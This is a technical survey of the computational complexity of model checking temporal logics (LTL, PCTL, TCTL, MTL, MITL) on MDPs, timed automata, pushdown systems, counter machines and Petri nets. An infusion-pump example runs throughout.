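Checking LTL on MDPs is 2EXPTIME-complete, so no translation can remove the second exponential for all formulas. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved the lower bound by encoding an alternating Turing machine with 2ⁿ memory cells. Such a machine corresponds to a game between two players, one of whom wants the machine to accept. In the encoding, the MDP's strategy determines that player's moves, while the opponent's moves are random.

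The strategy must also write out the machine's whole memory after every move, cell by cell, each with an n-bit address. It could change a cell incorrectly, and a short LTL formula cannot directly compare two cells that are exponentially many steps apart. A random draw therefore selects one address to check, and the strategy must repeat what it wrote there. The formula compares the two entries if their addresses match.

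With n = 20, a single false entry among a million cells has about a one-in-a-million chance of detection. But the formula requires the strategy to complete an accepting computation infinitely often, so a strategy that keeps cheating is eventually caught with probability 1. An honest strategy succeeds if its player can win the game. If the opponent can win, the random choices eventually match the opponent's winning moves throughout one round, and the strategy fails. The MDP therefore violates the negated formula exactly when the machine accepts.

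### Two undecidable problems for PCTL

Checking a PCTL formula against a finite model takes polynomial time, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a PCTL formula has a model. This second problem was open for about 30 years until Chodil and Kučera (2025), in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, proved that it is "highly undecidable", which makes it harder than the halting problem. It is still highly undecidable when F and G are the only temporal operators.

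One difficulty is that some satisfiable formulas have no finite model. An example is P>0 (G(¬alarm ∧ P>0 (F alarm))), which means that, with positive probability, the pump never raises an alarm even though one always remains possible. In a finite model, as long as an alarm remained possible, the chance of one within some fixed number of steps would be at least some fixed positive value, so an alarm would eventually occur with probability 1. In an infinite model, the risk can keep shrinking. If it is 1/4 at the first step, 1/8 at the second and so on, the chance that no alarm ever occurs is about 58 per cent.

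Chodil and Kučera encode a machine with two counters that can each hold any whole number. A formula has only finitely many labels, so they represent a counter's value by a pair of probabilities. Increasing the counter by one changes the pair according to a fixed rule. The hard part was ruling out models in which one state is replaced by several whose probabilities have the right average but the wrong individual values. To do this, they chose pairs that are corners of a convex shape, since a corner is not an average of other points in the shape.

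It follows that no sound and complete proof system for PCTL exists. A verifier can still certify that a given pump model meets a PCTL specification, but no general procedure can detect every contradictory specification before modelling begins. If a specification uses only the probability bounds =0, >0, =1 and <1, satisfiability is decidable and EXPTIME-complete, as it is for CTL.

Brázdil and colleagues proved in 2006 that finding a strategy for a PCTL goal is also undecidable in general if the strategy may depend on the history. Ordinary PCTL checking on an MDP is easier because it finds the worst strategy separately for each P operator, whereas a controller needs one strategy that satisfies all parts of the formula together, including nested ones. The same need for consistency makes CTL module checking harder than ATL checking, though still decidable. Adding numerical bounds makes the problem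 undecidable.

### Imprecise probabilities

The 0.01 probability of an alarm after a dose would come from data, and the true value might lie anywhere between 0.005 and 0.02. An interval MDP uses such ranges instead of single probabilities. With this range, the probability of an alarm within four steps in the original Markov chain lies between 0.0056 and 0.0224. The property P≤0.015 (F≤4 alarm) held for the point estimate but fails for some values in the range.

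The probabilities may vary within their ranges each time the system visits a state, so the checker has to find the worst case. It can list the extreme distributions, those at the corners of the allowed set, and treat each as an action in an ordinary MDP, but there may be exponentially many. In an example from Bahmani and colleagues, a state with 21 successors has about 3.9 million extreme distributions.

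In *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties*, Puggelli, Li and colleagues (2013) avoid the list by using convex optimisation. For intervals, the worst distribution is easy to find once the checker has computed how bad each successor is. The checker gives every successor its minimum probability, then assigns the rest to the worst successors first, up to their maximums. Puggelli and colleagues proved that PCTL checking without step bounds takes polynomial time, whereas the best earlier bound was coNP. Their result also covers other convex sets, such as ellipsoids, which can describe statistical errors less pessimistically than intervals.

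Properties with step bounds take longer to check. On an ordinary Markov chain, the checker can repeatedly square the matrix of transition probabilities, so ten squarings cover 1,024 steps. If the probabilities can change at every step, this shortcut does not work, and the running time grows with the step bound itself rather than with its number of digits.

These results concern a check that assumes the worst case for both the controller's choices and the uncertain probabilities. By contrast, finding a good controller is a game, because the controller is chosen to raise a value that the uncertain probabilities may lower. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies this game for discounted rewards. Evaluating a fixed controller takes polynomial time. Deciding whether some controller guarantees a given value is in NP and at least as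 hard as solving parity games, for which no polynomial-time algorithm was known as of April 2026.

*Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method for evaluating a fixed controller that uses only the current state. The method handles temporal goals, including all LTL formulas once a deterministic automaton is part of the model. The paper's algorithm repeatedly improves such a controller until it is optimal. In experiments, it scaled much better than listing the corners on two families of benchmarks with increasing numbers of successors per state, but listing the corners was faster on a third, where states had few successors. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) reports that the problem is undecidable in general if the controller cannot observe the full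 state.

When transition probabilities are given as intervals, both the worst-case result and the type of automaton needed can depend on whether an interval includes zero. Suppose the chance that a nurse resets the alarm at each step is between 0.0001 and 0.9. The pump then returns to idle infinitely often with probability 1, whatever the values in that range. If the lower end is 0, in the worst case nobody ever resets the alarm and that probability is 0. Bahmani and colleagues show that good-for-MDPs automata are enough if every possible transition has a positive minimum probability. Otherwise the uncertainty acts like an opponent who can delete transitions, and the checker needs a deterministic parity automaton or one whose guesses stay correct against any opponent.

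It may not be possible to tell from records alone which case applies, since a transition nobody has observed may be impossible or merely rare. Most of these methods also assume that the uncertain values in different states are independent. If one worn sensor affects several states, the check includes combinations of values that cannot occur together, so its result is safe but pessimistic. Pérez notes that dropping the assumption makes the results less conservative and the problems harder.

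### Estimating probabilities by simulation

Statistical model checking simulates many independent runs and counts how many satisfy the formula. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives a sufficient number of runs. For the estimate to lie within ε of the true probability, except with probability at most δ, it is enough to simulate

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, N is 18,445. That is too imprecise to distinguish the pump's 0.011225 from the limit of 0.015. An error of at most 0.001 is small enough but requires about 1.84 million runs, whereas the exact calculation took four rows of arithmetic.

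Simulation is most useful for large models, because the number of runs it needs does not depend on the number of states. For a ward whose twenty pumps compete for the same staff, 18,445 runs of four steps involve about 1.5 million pump steps, while the joint graph has 3.5 billion states. In *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing*, Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues (2013) describe approximation methods that are polynomial in the size of a succinct description of the system, such as its program. These methods avoid state explosion by accepting a small error in the estimate and a small chance that the error is larger.

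Estimating the probability of a rare event takes far more runs, because most runs don't contain the event. If the probability is one in a million, estimating it to within 10 per cent of its value at 95 per cent confidence takes nearly 400 million runs. Formulas without a deadline also remain a problem, unless the tester knows something about the structure of the model.

MDPs are even harder to sample, because a simulator needs a strategy before it can produce a run. A million simulations of a cautious strategy support a risk bound for that strategy only. To bound the risk for every strategy, the tester has to find the most dangerous one, which random sampling may never find.

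## Real-time logics: how deadlines change the cost

A bound such as F≤4 counts transitions, but a hospital sets deadlines in seconds. For example, an alarm must sound within 5 seconds of a sensor fault. The standard model for such deadlines is the timed automaton (Alur and Dill, *A theory of timed automata*, 1994), a finite automaton with real-valued clocks that all advance at the same rate. A transition can compare clocks with constants and reset some of them to zero.

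Suppose the pump's software reads the sensor every 2 seconds, and the alarm sounds at most 1 second after a reading that finds a fault. Clock y measures the time since the last reading, and clock x the time since the fault.

| From | To | Condition | Clock reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | working | y = 2 | y |
| working | faulty | y < 2 | x |
| faulty | detected | y = 2 | y |
| detected | alarm | y ≤ 1 | none |
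| alarm | working | none | y |

A run must keep taking transitions forever, so a run that misses a reading at y = 2 gets stuck and does not count. If a fault occurs just after a reading, the next reading comes almost 2 seconds later, and the alarm may take 1 second more. The alarm therefore sounds less than 3 seconds after the fault, which meets the pump's deadline. If the pump read the sensor only every 5 seconds, the alarm could take almost 6 seconds.

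### Clock regions

The clocks have infinitely many possible values, so a checker cannot search them one by one. Alur and Dill divide the values into finitely many regions. Two settings of the clocks are in the same region if they meet three conditions:

- Each clock has the same whole-number part in both, or exceeds in both the largest constant that the automaton compares it with.
- The fractional parts of the clocks that have not passed their largest constants come in the same order.
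- The same clocks among these are exactly at a whole number.

The whole-number parts determine which conditions hold now, and the order of the fractional parts determines which clock reaches a whole number next. For instance, y reaches 1 before x does whether the clocks start at x = 0.3 and y = 0.7 or at x = 0.1 and y = 0.2. Any sequence of transitions possible from one point of a region is possible from every other point in it, though perhaps at slightly different times.

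For the pump, the largest constants are 5 for x (from the deadline) and 2 for y. Clock x can equal one of the six numbers from 0 to 5, lie in one of the five gaps between them, or exceed 5, which makes 12 positions. Clock y has 6. Of the 72 combinations, ten put both clocks in gaps, and each of these splits into three regions according to which fractional part is larger or whether they are equal. The total is 92. In general, with a set C of clocks and a largest constant cₓ for each clock x, the number of regions is at most

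|C|! × 2^|C| × ∏ (2cₓ + 2).

The product counts the positions of the separate clocks, and the other two factors account for the possible orders and ties among the fractional parts. The formula gives 576 for the pump, which is an overestimate. For a ward of twenty pumps with one clock each and a largest constant of 5, it gives about 10⁴⁶.

Pairing each location of the automaton with each region gives a finite graph. The earlier search methods work on this graph if they also exclude paths that correspond only to Zeno runs, in which infinitely many transitions happen within a finite time. To exclude these paths, the checker requires that each clock is infinitely often either at zero or past its largest constant. This requirement works exactly like a fairness condition with one set of states per clock.

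Reachability is NL-complete in an explicit graph, but Alur and Dill proved that it is PSPACE-complete in a timed automaton. Polynomial memory is enough because the checker can guess a path and store one region at a time. To prove hardness, they encode a Turing machine with n memory cells as a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks. The automaton resets a cell's clock at a moment that depends on the symbol in the cell, so it can later read the symbol from the clock's value. A small automaton can therefore hold as much information in its clocks as a concurrent program does in its variables.

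Reachability in timed automata is PSPACE-complete even if all times are whole numbers, so real-valued time is not the source of the difficulty. It also stays PSPACE-complete if the constants are written in unary instead of binary. The number of clocks matters more: reachability is NL-complete with one clock and NP-hard with two. It becomes undecidable if conditions can add clock values together.

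### TCTL: a deadline on each quantifier

*Model-Checking in Dense Real-Time* (Alur, Courcoubetis and Dill, 1993) added deadlines to CTL's operators. In the resulting logic, TCTL, the pump's requirement is AG(fault → AF≤5 alarm). TCTL has a continuous semantics, meaning that a formula has a truth value at every instant, not only when a transition happens.

The checker adds a clock to measure the formula's deadlines, builds the region graph and labels it as in CTL model checking. The algorithm in *Model-checking in dense real-time* runs in time linear in the size of the automaton's graph and the length of the formula, but exponential in the number of clocks and the length of the timing constraints. The problem is PSPACE-complete, as is reachability in timed automata, so adding a deadline to a CTL formula does not make the check harder than reachability in terms of complexity class.

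TCTL also allows exact deadlines, such as AF=5 alarm. The checker can still evaluate one deadline at a time, as in CTL, because each state includes the clock values. On automata with one clock, TCTL checking takes polynomial time if the formula contains only upper and lower time limits, but it is PSPACE-complete if the formula also contains exact times. Testing a TCTL specification for contradictions is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every formula whether some timed automaton satisfies it.

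### Exact times in linear-time logic

Deadlines cause problems sooner for linear-time requirements. An engineer might write the specification as a timed automaton and ask whether it accepts every run of the pump. Alur and Dill proved that this question is undecidable in general, but PSPACE-complete if the specification automaton is deterministic. The LTL method needs an automaton that accepts the violations, and for some timed automata no such automaton exists. For example, an automaton needs only one clock to recognise that some pair of doses is exactly 60 seconds apart, because it can guess the first dose of the pair and start the clock there. To recognise that *no* pair is exactly 60 seconds apart, it would have to time every dose in the past minute, and the number of those doses has no limit.

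Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time intervals to the operators of LTL and is closed under negation. It can express the pump's requirement, as G(fault → F≤5 alarm), and exact times, as in F=5 alarm. Its formulas have two common interpretations. In the continuous one, a formula is true or false at every instant. In the event-based one, a run is a timed word, a sequence of events with their times, and formulas refer only to the moments of those events. Suppose a fault occurs at time 0 and the alarm starts at 3 seconds and is still sounding at 5, with no other events by then. At the fault, F=5 alarm is true under the continuous interpretation but false under the event-based one, because no event occurs at 5 seconds.

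MTL satisfiability is undecidable under the continuous interpretation. A run can encode the memory of a Turing machine as a series of events within one second, one event per cell. Any number of cells fits, because an interval of real numbers can always be divided further. The next second encodes the memory after one more step of the machine. The formula G(p ↔ F=1 p) copies a symbol p in an unchanged cell to the same position one second later. A formula can also state the rules by which cells near the machine's current position change. The whole formula is then satisfiable exactly when the machine has a computation of the required kind. *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality*, by Alur, Feder and Henzinger, uses this encoding to show that satisfiability is even harder than the halting problem. Model checking is also undecidable, because a timed automaton that allows every run violates ¬φ exactly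 when φ is satisfiable.

### Copies with insertion errors

Ouaknine and Worrell's *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words* showed that the same argument fails for timed words, although researchers had long believed it worked. An event-based formula can require each p to have a copy exactly one second later, but it cannot rule out a copy without an original. Such a formula is evaluated only at events, so if no event happened one second earlier, it cannot detect that the original is missing. The formula therefore describes a faulty machine whose memory can gain extra symbols at any time but never loses any. Adding operators that refer to the past makes the extra symbols detectable, and MTL becomes undecidable again.

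Ouaknine and Worrell proved that satisfiability and model checking are decidable over finite timed words. Their algorithm translates the formula into an alternating automaton that starts a new timer for each obligation. The number of timers has no limit, so the regions no longer form a finite graph. The algorithm instead lists the obligations in order of their timers' fractional parts, which turns each configuration into a word over a finite alphabet. By Higman's lemma, any infinite sequence of such words contains a word that can be obtained by deleting letters from a later one. The later configuration has at least the same obligations, so anything that satisfies it also satisfies the earlier one. The search can therefore abandon the later configuration, so every branch ends.

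The check may take extraordinarily long. Its complexity is non-primitive recursive, which means that no program can compute a bound on the running time if the number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before the loop starts. The best-known function that grows this fast is Ackermann's, whose value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. Ouaknine and Worrell derive the lower bound from automata that store messages in a queue. An exact one-second delay between writing and reading each message keeps the messages in order.

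In *On Metric Temporal Logic and Faulty Turing Machines*, Ouaknine and Worrell showed that event-based MTL is also undecidable over infinite timed words. Their proof uses a queue machine that has insertion errors but can test whether a queue is empty. The machine simulates a Turing machine in a fixed number of memory cells. When the simulation runs out of cells, the queue machine removes one and starts the simulation again, until no cells are left. It then begins a new round with one more cell than it had at the start of the last. Each simulation reduces the number of cells by at most one, and by exactly one only if no error occurred. If the Turing machine halts after using n cells, some simulation in every large enough round must reduce the number from n to n − 1. That simulation has no errors, so it halts and stops the whole machine. The queue machine can therefore complete infinitely many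 rounds exactly when the Turing machine never halts.

### MITL: allowing some tolerance

Metric interval temporal logic (MITL) is MTL without exact intervals such as "exactly 5 seconds". Few physical systems react that precisely, and an engineer who writes "exactly 5" may accept anything from 4.9 to 5.1. Alur and colleagues proved that satisfiability and model checking for MITL are EXPSPACE-complete under the continuous interpretation. Bouyer, Markey and colleagues note in *The Cost of Punctuality* that the known complexity results for MITL also hold under the event-based interpretation.

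It is easiest to see why tolerance helps by considering an assumption about the environment. Suppose the pump must work correctly if a central monitor acknowledges every alarm. To find a violation, the checker needs a run that satisfies the assumption, so its automaton must track every alarm.

- If the monitor has to respond within 5 seconds, one clock is enough. Only the oldest unacknowledged alarm matters, because an acknowledgement in time for that alarm is also in time for the later ones.
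- If the response has to come between 4 and 5 seconds after the alarm, one acknowledgement can serve all the alarms in a one-second stretch. The automaton needs several clocks, but their number is limited.
- If the response has to come after exactly 5 seconds, each alarm needs an acknowledgement at its own instant. Any number of alarms can be waiting at once, so no fixed number of clocks is enough.

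Let K be one more than the largest constant in the formula. Alur and colleagues' automaton needs a number of clocks proportional to K for each subformula with a two-sided interval, such as "between 4 and 5". K can grow exponentially with the number of digits in the largest constant, which explains why checking satisfiability needs exponential memory. If every interval starts at 0 or has no upper bound, the number of clocks does not depend on K, and satisfiability is PSPACE-complete.

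For a formula with N symbols and a largest constant of K − 1, the time bounds are on the order of 2^(N log(NK)) for one-sided intervals and 2^(NK log(NK)) for two-sided ones. With N = 10 and a largest constant of 5, these are about 2^59 and 2^354. With a largest constant of 3,600, they are about 2^151 and 2^545,000. More precise constants also raise the bounds, because the method first converts all constants to whole numbers. An interval from 4.9 to 5.1 becomes 49 to 51, and one from 4.99 to 5.01 becomes 499 to 501, which makes K almost ten times as large.

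MITL can still express some exact times. "The *next* alarm after the fault comes after exactly 5 seconds" is equivalent to having no alarm before the 5-second mark and one no later than it. Each condition bounds the time on only one side. MITL cannot require an alarm at exactly 5 seconds while allowing earlier ones. Krishna, Madnani and colleagues report in *Generalizing Non-punctuality for Timed Temporal Logic with Freeze Quantifiers* that MITL remains EXPSPACE-complete with operators that refer to the past.

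The model checker negates the MITL formula, translates it into a timed automaton, forms the product with the model and tests whether the product has any runs. This takes time polynomial in the size of the model's graph and exponential in the model's timing constraints. The time is also exponential in the untimed part of the formula and doubly exponential in the formula's timing constraints, though the double exponential disappears if the intervals are one-sided. To improve the translation, *MITL Model Checking via Generalized Timed Automata and a New Liveness Algorithm* (2024) replaces ordinary timed automata with a more general kind, which requires a new algorithm for finding infinite runs.

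### Fragments that keep exact times

Some requirements do need exact times. Suppose the alarm must sound within 5 seconds of a fault, and the pump must stop exactly 1 second after that alarm:

G(fault → F≤5 (alarm ∧ F=1 stop)).

Suppose every fault must be followed within 5 seconds by an alarm that has a stop exactly 1 second after it. To find a violation, the checker must confirm that no alarm in the 5 seconds after some fault has such a stop. This seems to require an unbounded number of clocks if the alarm can signal any number of times. By contrast, finding a violation of G(fault → F=5 alarm) takes only one clock, because the checker can guess which fault has no alarm exactly 5 seconds later. Exact times can therefore be difficult to check when they are nested inside another deadline, even though they are not difficult on their own.

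Both formulas belong to safety MTL, where every "until" and "eventually" has a finite time limit once negations are moved inward to the basic facts. Each violation then has a bad prefix, so the algorithm for finite words can check the formula on infinite ones. But model checking still has non-primitive recursive complexity. Ouaknine and Worrell proved in *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable* that satisfiability is also decidable. *Complexity Hierarchies Beyond Elementary* (2013) lists satisfiability as complete for the class of problems whose difficulty grows like Ackermann's function.

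Bouyer and colleagues found fragments that allow exact times but are far easier to check. In bounded MTL, every interval has a finite length, so whether a formula is true depends only on an initial stretch of the run. This stretch can still contain a huge number of events, because a short formula can require the number of events to at least double every second for 2ⁿ seconds. For n = 10, the last second contains at least 2¹⁰²⁴ events.

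The algorithm arranges the run as a table, with one row for each second and matching events one above the other. It guesses the table from left to right, keeping only a narrow vertical strip and a summary of the rest of each row in memory, so it never stores all the events of a second at once. The table may be doubly exponentially wide, but it has only exponentially many rows, so exponential memory is enough.

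Unlike bounded MTL, coflat MTL can express a requirement that holds forever, because it contains LTL and bounded MTL and allows G in front of any of its formulas. Its only restriction is that the formula to the right of an "until" without a time limit must be plain LTL, with a matching rule for the dual operator. This allows the requirement about stopping the pump but excludes "Infinitely often, a test signal has a reply exactly 1 second later", because the exact time comes inside an unlimited "eventually".

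The restriction ensures that the automaton's timers matter for at most exponential total time in a run that violates the formula. After that, only LTL obligations remain. Model checking for coflat MTL is therefore EXPSPACE-complete, as for MITL. Bouyer and colleagues argue that coflat MTL covers virtually every specification engineers would reasonably want to check. They also say that their result is a theoretical bound and that the real test will be applying the method in practice.

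| Logic | Interpretation | Model checking | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCTL | continuous | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| MITL, one-sided intervals | continuous | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| MITL | both | EXPSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Bounded MTL | event-based | EXPSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Coflat MTL | event-based | EXPSPACE-complete | undecidable |
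| Safety MTL | event-based | non-primitive recursive | Ackermann-complete |
| MTL, finite runs | event-based | non-primitive recursive | non-primitive recursive |
| MTL, infinite runs | both | undecidable | undecidable |

Full MTL also becomes easier if the model sets a fixed maximum number of events per time unit. Ouaknine and Worrell cite Wilke's result that satisfiability is then decidable. This assumption is realistic for a pump whose processor can produce at most a thousand events per second.

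### Whole-number time

If all times are whole numbers, even full MTL is decidable, and its satisfiability and model-checking problems are EXPSPACE-complete. In LTL, F=3600 p becomes 3,600 "next" operators followed by p, while the number 3,600 has only 12 binary digits. Translating a formula into LTL can therefore make it exponentially longer, and a PSPACE algorithm applied to the result may need exponential memory.

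Writing the constants in unary removes this exponential, because the original formula is then as long as its deadlines. Bouyer and colleagues showed that coflat and bounded MTL also drop to PSPACE with unary constants, even with real-valued time. Demri and Nowak's *Reasoning about transfinite sequences* shows the same difference for an extension of LTL to systems with Zeno runs, which is EXPSPACE-complete with binary constants and PSPACE-complete with unary ones. Checking is easier still in branching time, where TCTL takes polynomial time if every transition of the Kripke structure takes one time unit.

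Whole-number time only approximates a physical system. Alur and Dill describe a timed automaton in which an event happens at every full second and each response has to be faster than the last. With real-valued times, this can continue forever. If all times are multiples of some fixed unit, however small, the automaton has no runs, because the delays cannot keep shrinking.

For ordinary deadlines, the approximation can be made safe by tightening the deadline. If a digital clock ticks once a second, two events that are 5 ticks apart may be between 4 and 6 seconds apart, so an engineer who needs the alarm within 5 seconds can require it within 4 ticks. The pump passes this stricter test because its alarm takes less than 3 seconds. A pump that takes up to 4.5 seconds would fail it, although it meets the real deadline. With ten ticks per second, the limit becomes 49 ticks and this pump passes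 too, but every constant in the specification is then about ten times as large.

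## Models with a call stack, counters or continuous variables

A timed automaton has infinitely many states, but its clock regions reduce them to a finite graph. Not every infinite model allows this. The stack of a recursive program and a queue of waiting alarms can both grow without limit, and a patient's glucose level changes continuously at varying rates. For some of these models an algorithm can check LTL but not CTL, and for others even reachability is undecidable.

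### Call stacks and the saturation algorithm

A pushdown system has a finite set of control locations and a stack. Each rule applies to a given location and top stack symbol, moves the system to a new location, and replaces the top symbol with zero or more symbols. A configuration is the current location and the whole stack. *Model Checking Procedural Programs*, by Alur, Bouajjani and Esparza, translates programs into such systems by making each procedure call push a symbol and each return remove one.

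Suppose the pump's software has a main program, m, and every alarm interrupts whatever is running and starts a handler, h. The pump is either running or locked. The table gives its rules, with the top of the stack on the left.

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (running, m) → (running, hm) | an alarm interrupts the main program |
| (running, h) → (running, hh) | an alarm interrupts a handler |
| (running, h) → (running, nothing) | a handler finishes |
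| (running, h) → (locked, h) | a handler crashes and locks the pump |
| (locked, h) → (running, hh) | a reset restarts the pump, with an extra handler to record the crash |

An engineer may want to know from which configurations the pump can return to its main program, (running, m). The CTL algorithm works backwards one step at a time, so it would find (running, hm), then (running, hhm), and so on without end.

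Bouajjani, Esparza and Maler, in *Reachability Analysis of Pushdown Automata*, avoid this by representing an infinite set of configurations with a finite automaton that reads the stack from the top. The automaton has one starting state for each control location. Here it begins with a single transition, which reads m and leads from "running" to a final state. The algorithm then applies the following instruction until nothing changes:

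If the system has a rule (p, γ) → (p′, w), and the automaton can read w from p′ and end in state q, the algorithm adds a transition from p to q labeled γ.

The new transition is justified because a configuration with γ on top of the stack can move in one step to one with w on top, which the automaton already accepts.

The pump's rule for a finished handler puts nothing on the stack. An automaton that starts in "running" and reads nothing stays there, so the algorithm adds a transition from "running" to itself that reads h. The automaton can now read hh from "running" and end there, so the reset rule adds a transition from "locked" to "running" that reads h. The algorithm then has no more transitions to add. The automaton accepts every configuration the pump can reach, so AG EF main holds, where "main" means (running, m). Without the reset rule, the algorithm would not add the second transition,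 and the automaton would accept no locked configuration.

This method, called saturation, always ends because it adds transitions but never states. Three states and two stack symbols allow at most 18 transitions. In general, the algorithm takes polynomial time.

### Why CTL is harder than LTL on a stack

The requirement GF main fails because alarms can keep interrupting handlers forever. On a finite graph, a checker would find such a violation as a cycle, but here the stack keeps growing, so no configuration occurs twice.

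Bouajjani and colleagues look for a weaker kind of repetition, in which the system gets from some location and top symbol back to the same pair without using the stack below, and passes through an accepting location of the Büchi automaton on the way. In the pump, (running, h) leads to (running, hh), which has the same location and top symbol, so the system can repeat this step forever. Saturation finds all such repetitions. Checking LTL on pushdown systems is EXPTIME-complete in general, but for a fixed formula it takes time polynomial in the size of the system.

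Walukiewicz, in *Model checking CTL Properties of Pushdown Systems*, proved that checking CTL on pushdown systems is also EXPTIME-complete. Göller and Lohrey (2009), in *Branching-time model checking of one-counter processes*, report that the problem stays EXPTIME-hard even for a fixed formula. On finite graphs, CTL is never harder to check than LTL, but on pushdown systems, checking a fixed CTL formula can take exponential time, whereas checking any fixed LTL formula takes polynomial time.

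Walukiewicz's proof encodes an alternating Turing machine with n memory cells. The pushdown system explores the machine's possible computations one branch at a time. It pushes a guess at the next memory contents on top of the current ones, and removes the guess once that branch has accepted. Testing a guess would mean taking both memory contents off the stack, which would destroy the record the system needs to continue. A CTL formula can require a path that never performs these tests but on which each one would succeed. An LTL formula describes only what happens on the path. It can compare neighbouring memory contents as they appear, but its length must then grow with n.

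The formula AG EF main belongs to EF, the fragment of CTL that allows negation but has only EX and EF as temporal operators. Checking EF on pushdown systems is PSPACE-complete, and Bouajjani and colleagues showed that it is PSPACE-hard even for a single fixed formula. They also argued that their method needs only polynomial memory for this fragment. Walukiewicz reports that a closer analysis found no obvious way to implement their method within that limit, and gives a different algorithm that stays within it.

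LTL cannot express some requirements on procedures. One example is "if the line is clamped when a handler starts, it is clamped when that handler returns". Checking this means matching each return with its own call, and any number of other handlers may run in between. Checking arbitrary requirements that need a stack is undecidable. Alur, Bouajjani and Esparza describe logics in which the requirement's stack grows and shrinks together with the program's, and checking these remains decidable.

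### Boolean programs

A Boolean program has recursive procedures and variables that are either true or false. Encoding the values of the variables in the control locations and stack symbols gives an ordinary pushdown system, but may multiply its size by 2ᵐ (about a billion for m = 30), where m is the largest number of variables that any procedure can use.

Godefroid and Yannakakis showed in *Analysis of Boolean Programs* that this growth is partly unavoidable. For a fixed formula, checking CTL on Boolean programs is 2EXPTIME-complete, while checking LTL, or even just reachability, is EXPTIME-complete. Their proof uses a recursive procedure that decides whether an alternating Turing machine accepts from given memory contents. The procedure calls itself on every possible next contents and combines the answers with "or" or "and", depending on the current step.

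This procedure has to pass the machine's whole memory as an argument. If the number of bits that procedures share is at most logarithmic in the size of the program, reachability and LTL checking drop to PSPACE. Forbidding recursion brings reachability, LTL and CTL checking all down to PSPACE. With recursion, CTL checking is easier for deterministic programs, where it is EXPTIME-complete. Godefroid and Yannakakis therefore point out that moving a program's nondeterministic choices to its initial state, where possible, can make CTL checking exponentially faster.

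### From one counter to several

A stack with only one symbol, apart from a marker at the bottom, is a counter that the system can test for zero, because only the stack's height matters. CTL checking falls from EXPTIME-complete to PSPACE-complete on such systems, and Göller and Lohrey proved that it remains PSPACE-hard for a fixed formula.

They also showed that the truth of a CTL formula eventually repeats periodically as the counter grows. Let k be the number of control locations and K the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to k. For a formula of length m in the EF fragment, once the counter exceeds 2mk²K, the formula's truth depends only on the location and on the remainder when the counter is divided by K. With ten locations and a formula of length 10, K is 2,520 and the repetition starts by about five million. A checker therefore has to examine only finitely many counter values.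 For other CTL formulas, the period may be a power of K, with an exponent that depends on how deeply "until" operators are nested on their left sides.

A Petri net has several counters, called places, but cannot test whether they are zero. Vector addition systems are an equivalent model. In a net for a hospital, one place could count the waiting alarms, another the free nurses and a third the doses in stock. The transition "a nurse answers an alarm" takes one token from the alarm place and one from the nurse place.

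Checking LTL on Petri nets is EXPSPACE-complete if formulas refer only to actions, meaning which transitions occur. It is undecidable if formulas can also test whether a place is empty. Checking CTL is undecidable as well.

### How two counters make checking undecidable

Minsky showed in the 1960s that a machine with two counters can simulate any Turing machine if it can add one to a counter, subtract one and test for zero. The tape on each side of the Turing machine's head can be treated as a binary number. Moving the head adds a digit to one number and removes a digit from the other, which roughly doubles the first and halves the second.

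The simulation needs more than two numbers, so it stores a, b and c in one counter as 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ. To add one to a, the machine doubles this value by emptying the first counter and adding two to the second for each unit it removes. To test whether a is zero, it checks whether the value is odd. No algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine halts, so none can decide whether a two-counter machine does.

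A Petri net can store the two counters in two places, but it can only guess that a place is empty, because a transition that needs no tokens can also occur when there are some. The formula has to rule out wrong guesses. With labels for empty places, the LTL formula

G(guess₁ → empty₁) ∧ G(guess₂ → empty₂) ∧ F halt

is true of some run exactly when the machine halts.

CTL does not need those labels. Wherever the net guesses that a place is empty, it can have a side exit that takes a token from that place and leads to a state labelled "caught". The exit is open only if the guess is wrong, so the machine halts exactly when the net satisfies E[(¬EX caught) U halt]. As in Walukiewicz's proof, the formula refers to a test that the path never performs. LTL over actions cannot do this, because a run that does not take the exit does not show whether it was open.

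Decidable problems on Petri nets can also be extremely hard. Checking a requirement such as "no more than ten alarms ever wait at once" involves deciding whether a place can ever hold *at least* a given number of tokens, which is EXPSPACE-complete. Deciding whether the net can reach an *exact* state, such as no alarms waiting and five doses in stock, is Ackermann-complete. The complexity of this second problem had been open for decades until Leroux, and independently Czerwiński and Orlikowski, proved the matching lower bound in 2021.

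The table below gives the complexity in the size of the model, with the formula fixed. Each problem is complete for the class listed, except where the entry is "polynomial time" or "undecidable".

| Model | LTL | CTL |
|---|---|---|
| Finite graph | NL | NL |
| One counter with a zero test | polynomial time | PSPACE |
| Pushdown system | polynomial time | EXPTIME |
| Boolean program without recursion | PSPACE | PSPACE |
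| Boolean program | EXPTIME | 2EXPTIME |
| Petri net, formulas about actions (LTL) | EXPSPACE | undecidable |
| Petri net, formulas about empty places | undecidable | undecidable |
| Two counters with zero tests | undecidable | undecidable |

### Conditions that keep LTL decidable

To and Libkin (2009), in *Algorithmic metatheorems for decidable LTL model checking over infinite systems*, looked for a general reason why LTL survives on some infinite models. They write each state as a word or a tree and describe the transitions with finite automata that read two states side by side. LTL is decidable for a class of such models if it meets two conditions:

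- An algorithm can compute a finite automaton that recognises which states can reach which others.
- Combining a model in the class with any finite system gives another model in the class.

The second condition matters because an LTL checker combines the model with a Büchi automaton. If the algorithm in the first condition takes polynomial time, LTL checking takes time polynomial in the size of the model's description and exponential in the size of the formula, much as for finite graphs.

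A model can meet the first condition on its own but fail it when combined with a finite system. For example, if two counters can go up, go down or be tested for zero in any order, every pair of values can reach every other pair, so reachability is trivial. But a finite system can impose an order on these operations, and the combination is then a two-counter machine, for which reachability is undecidable.

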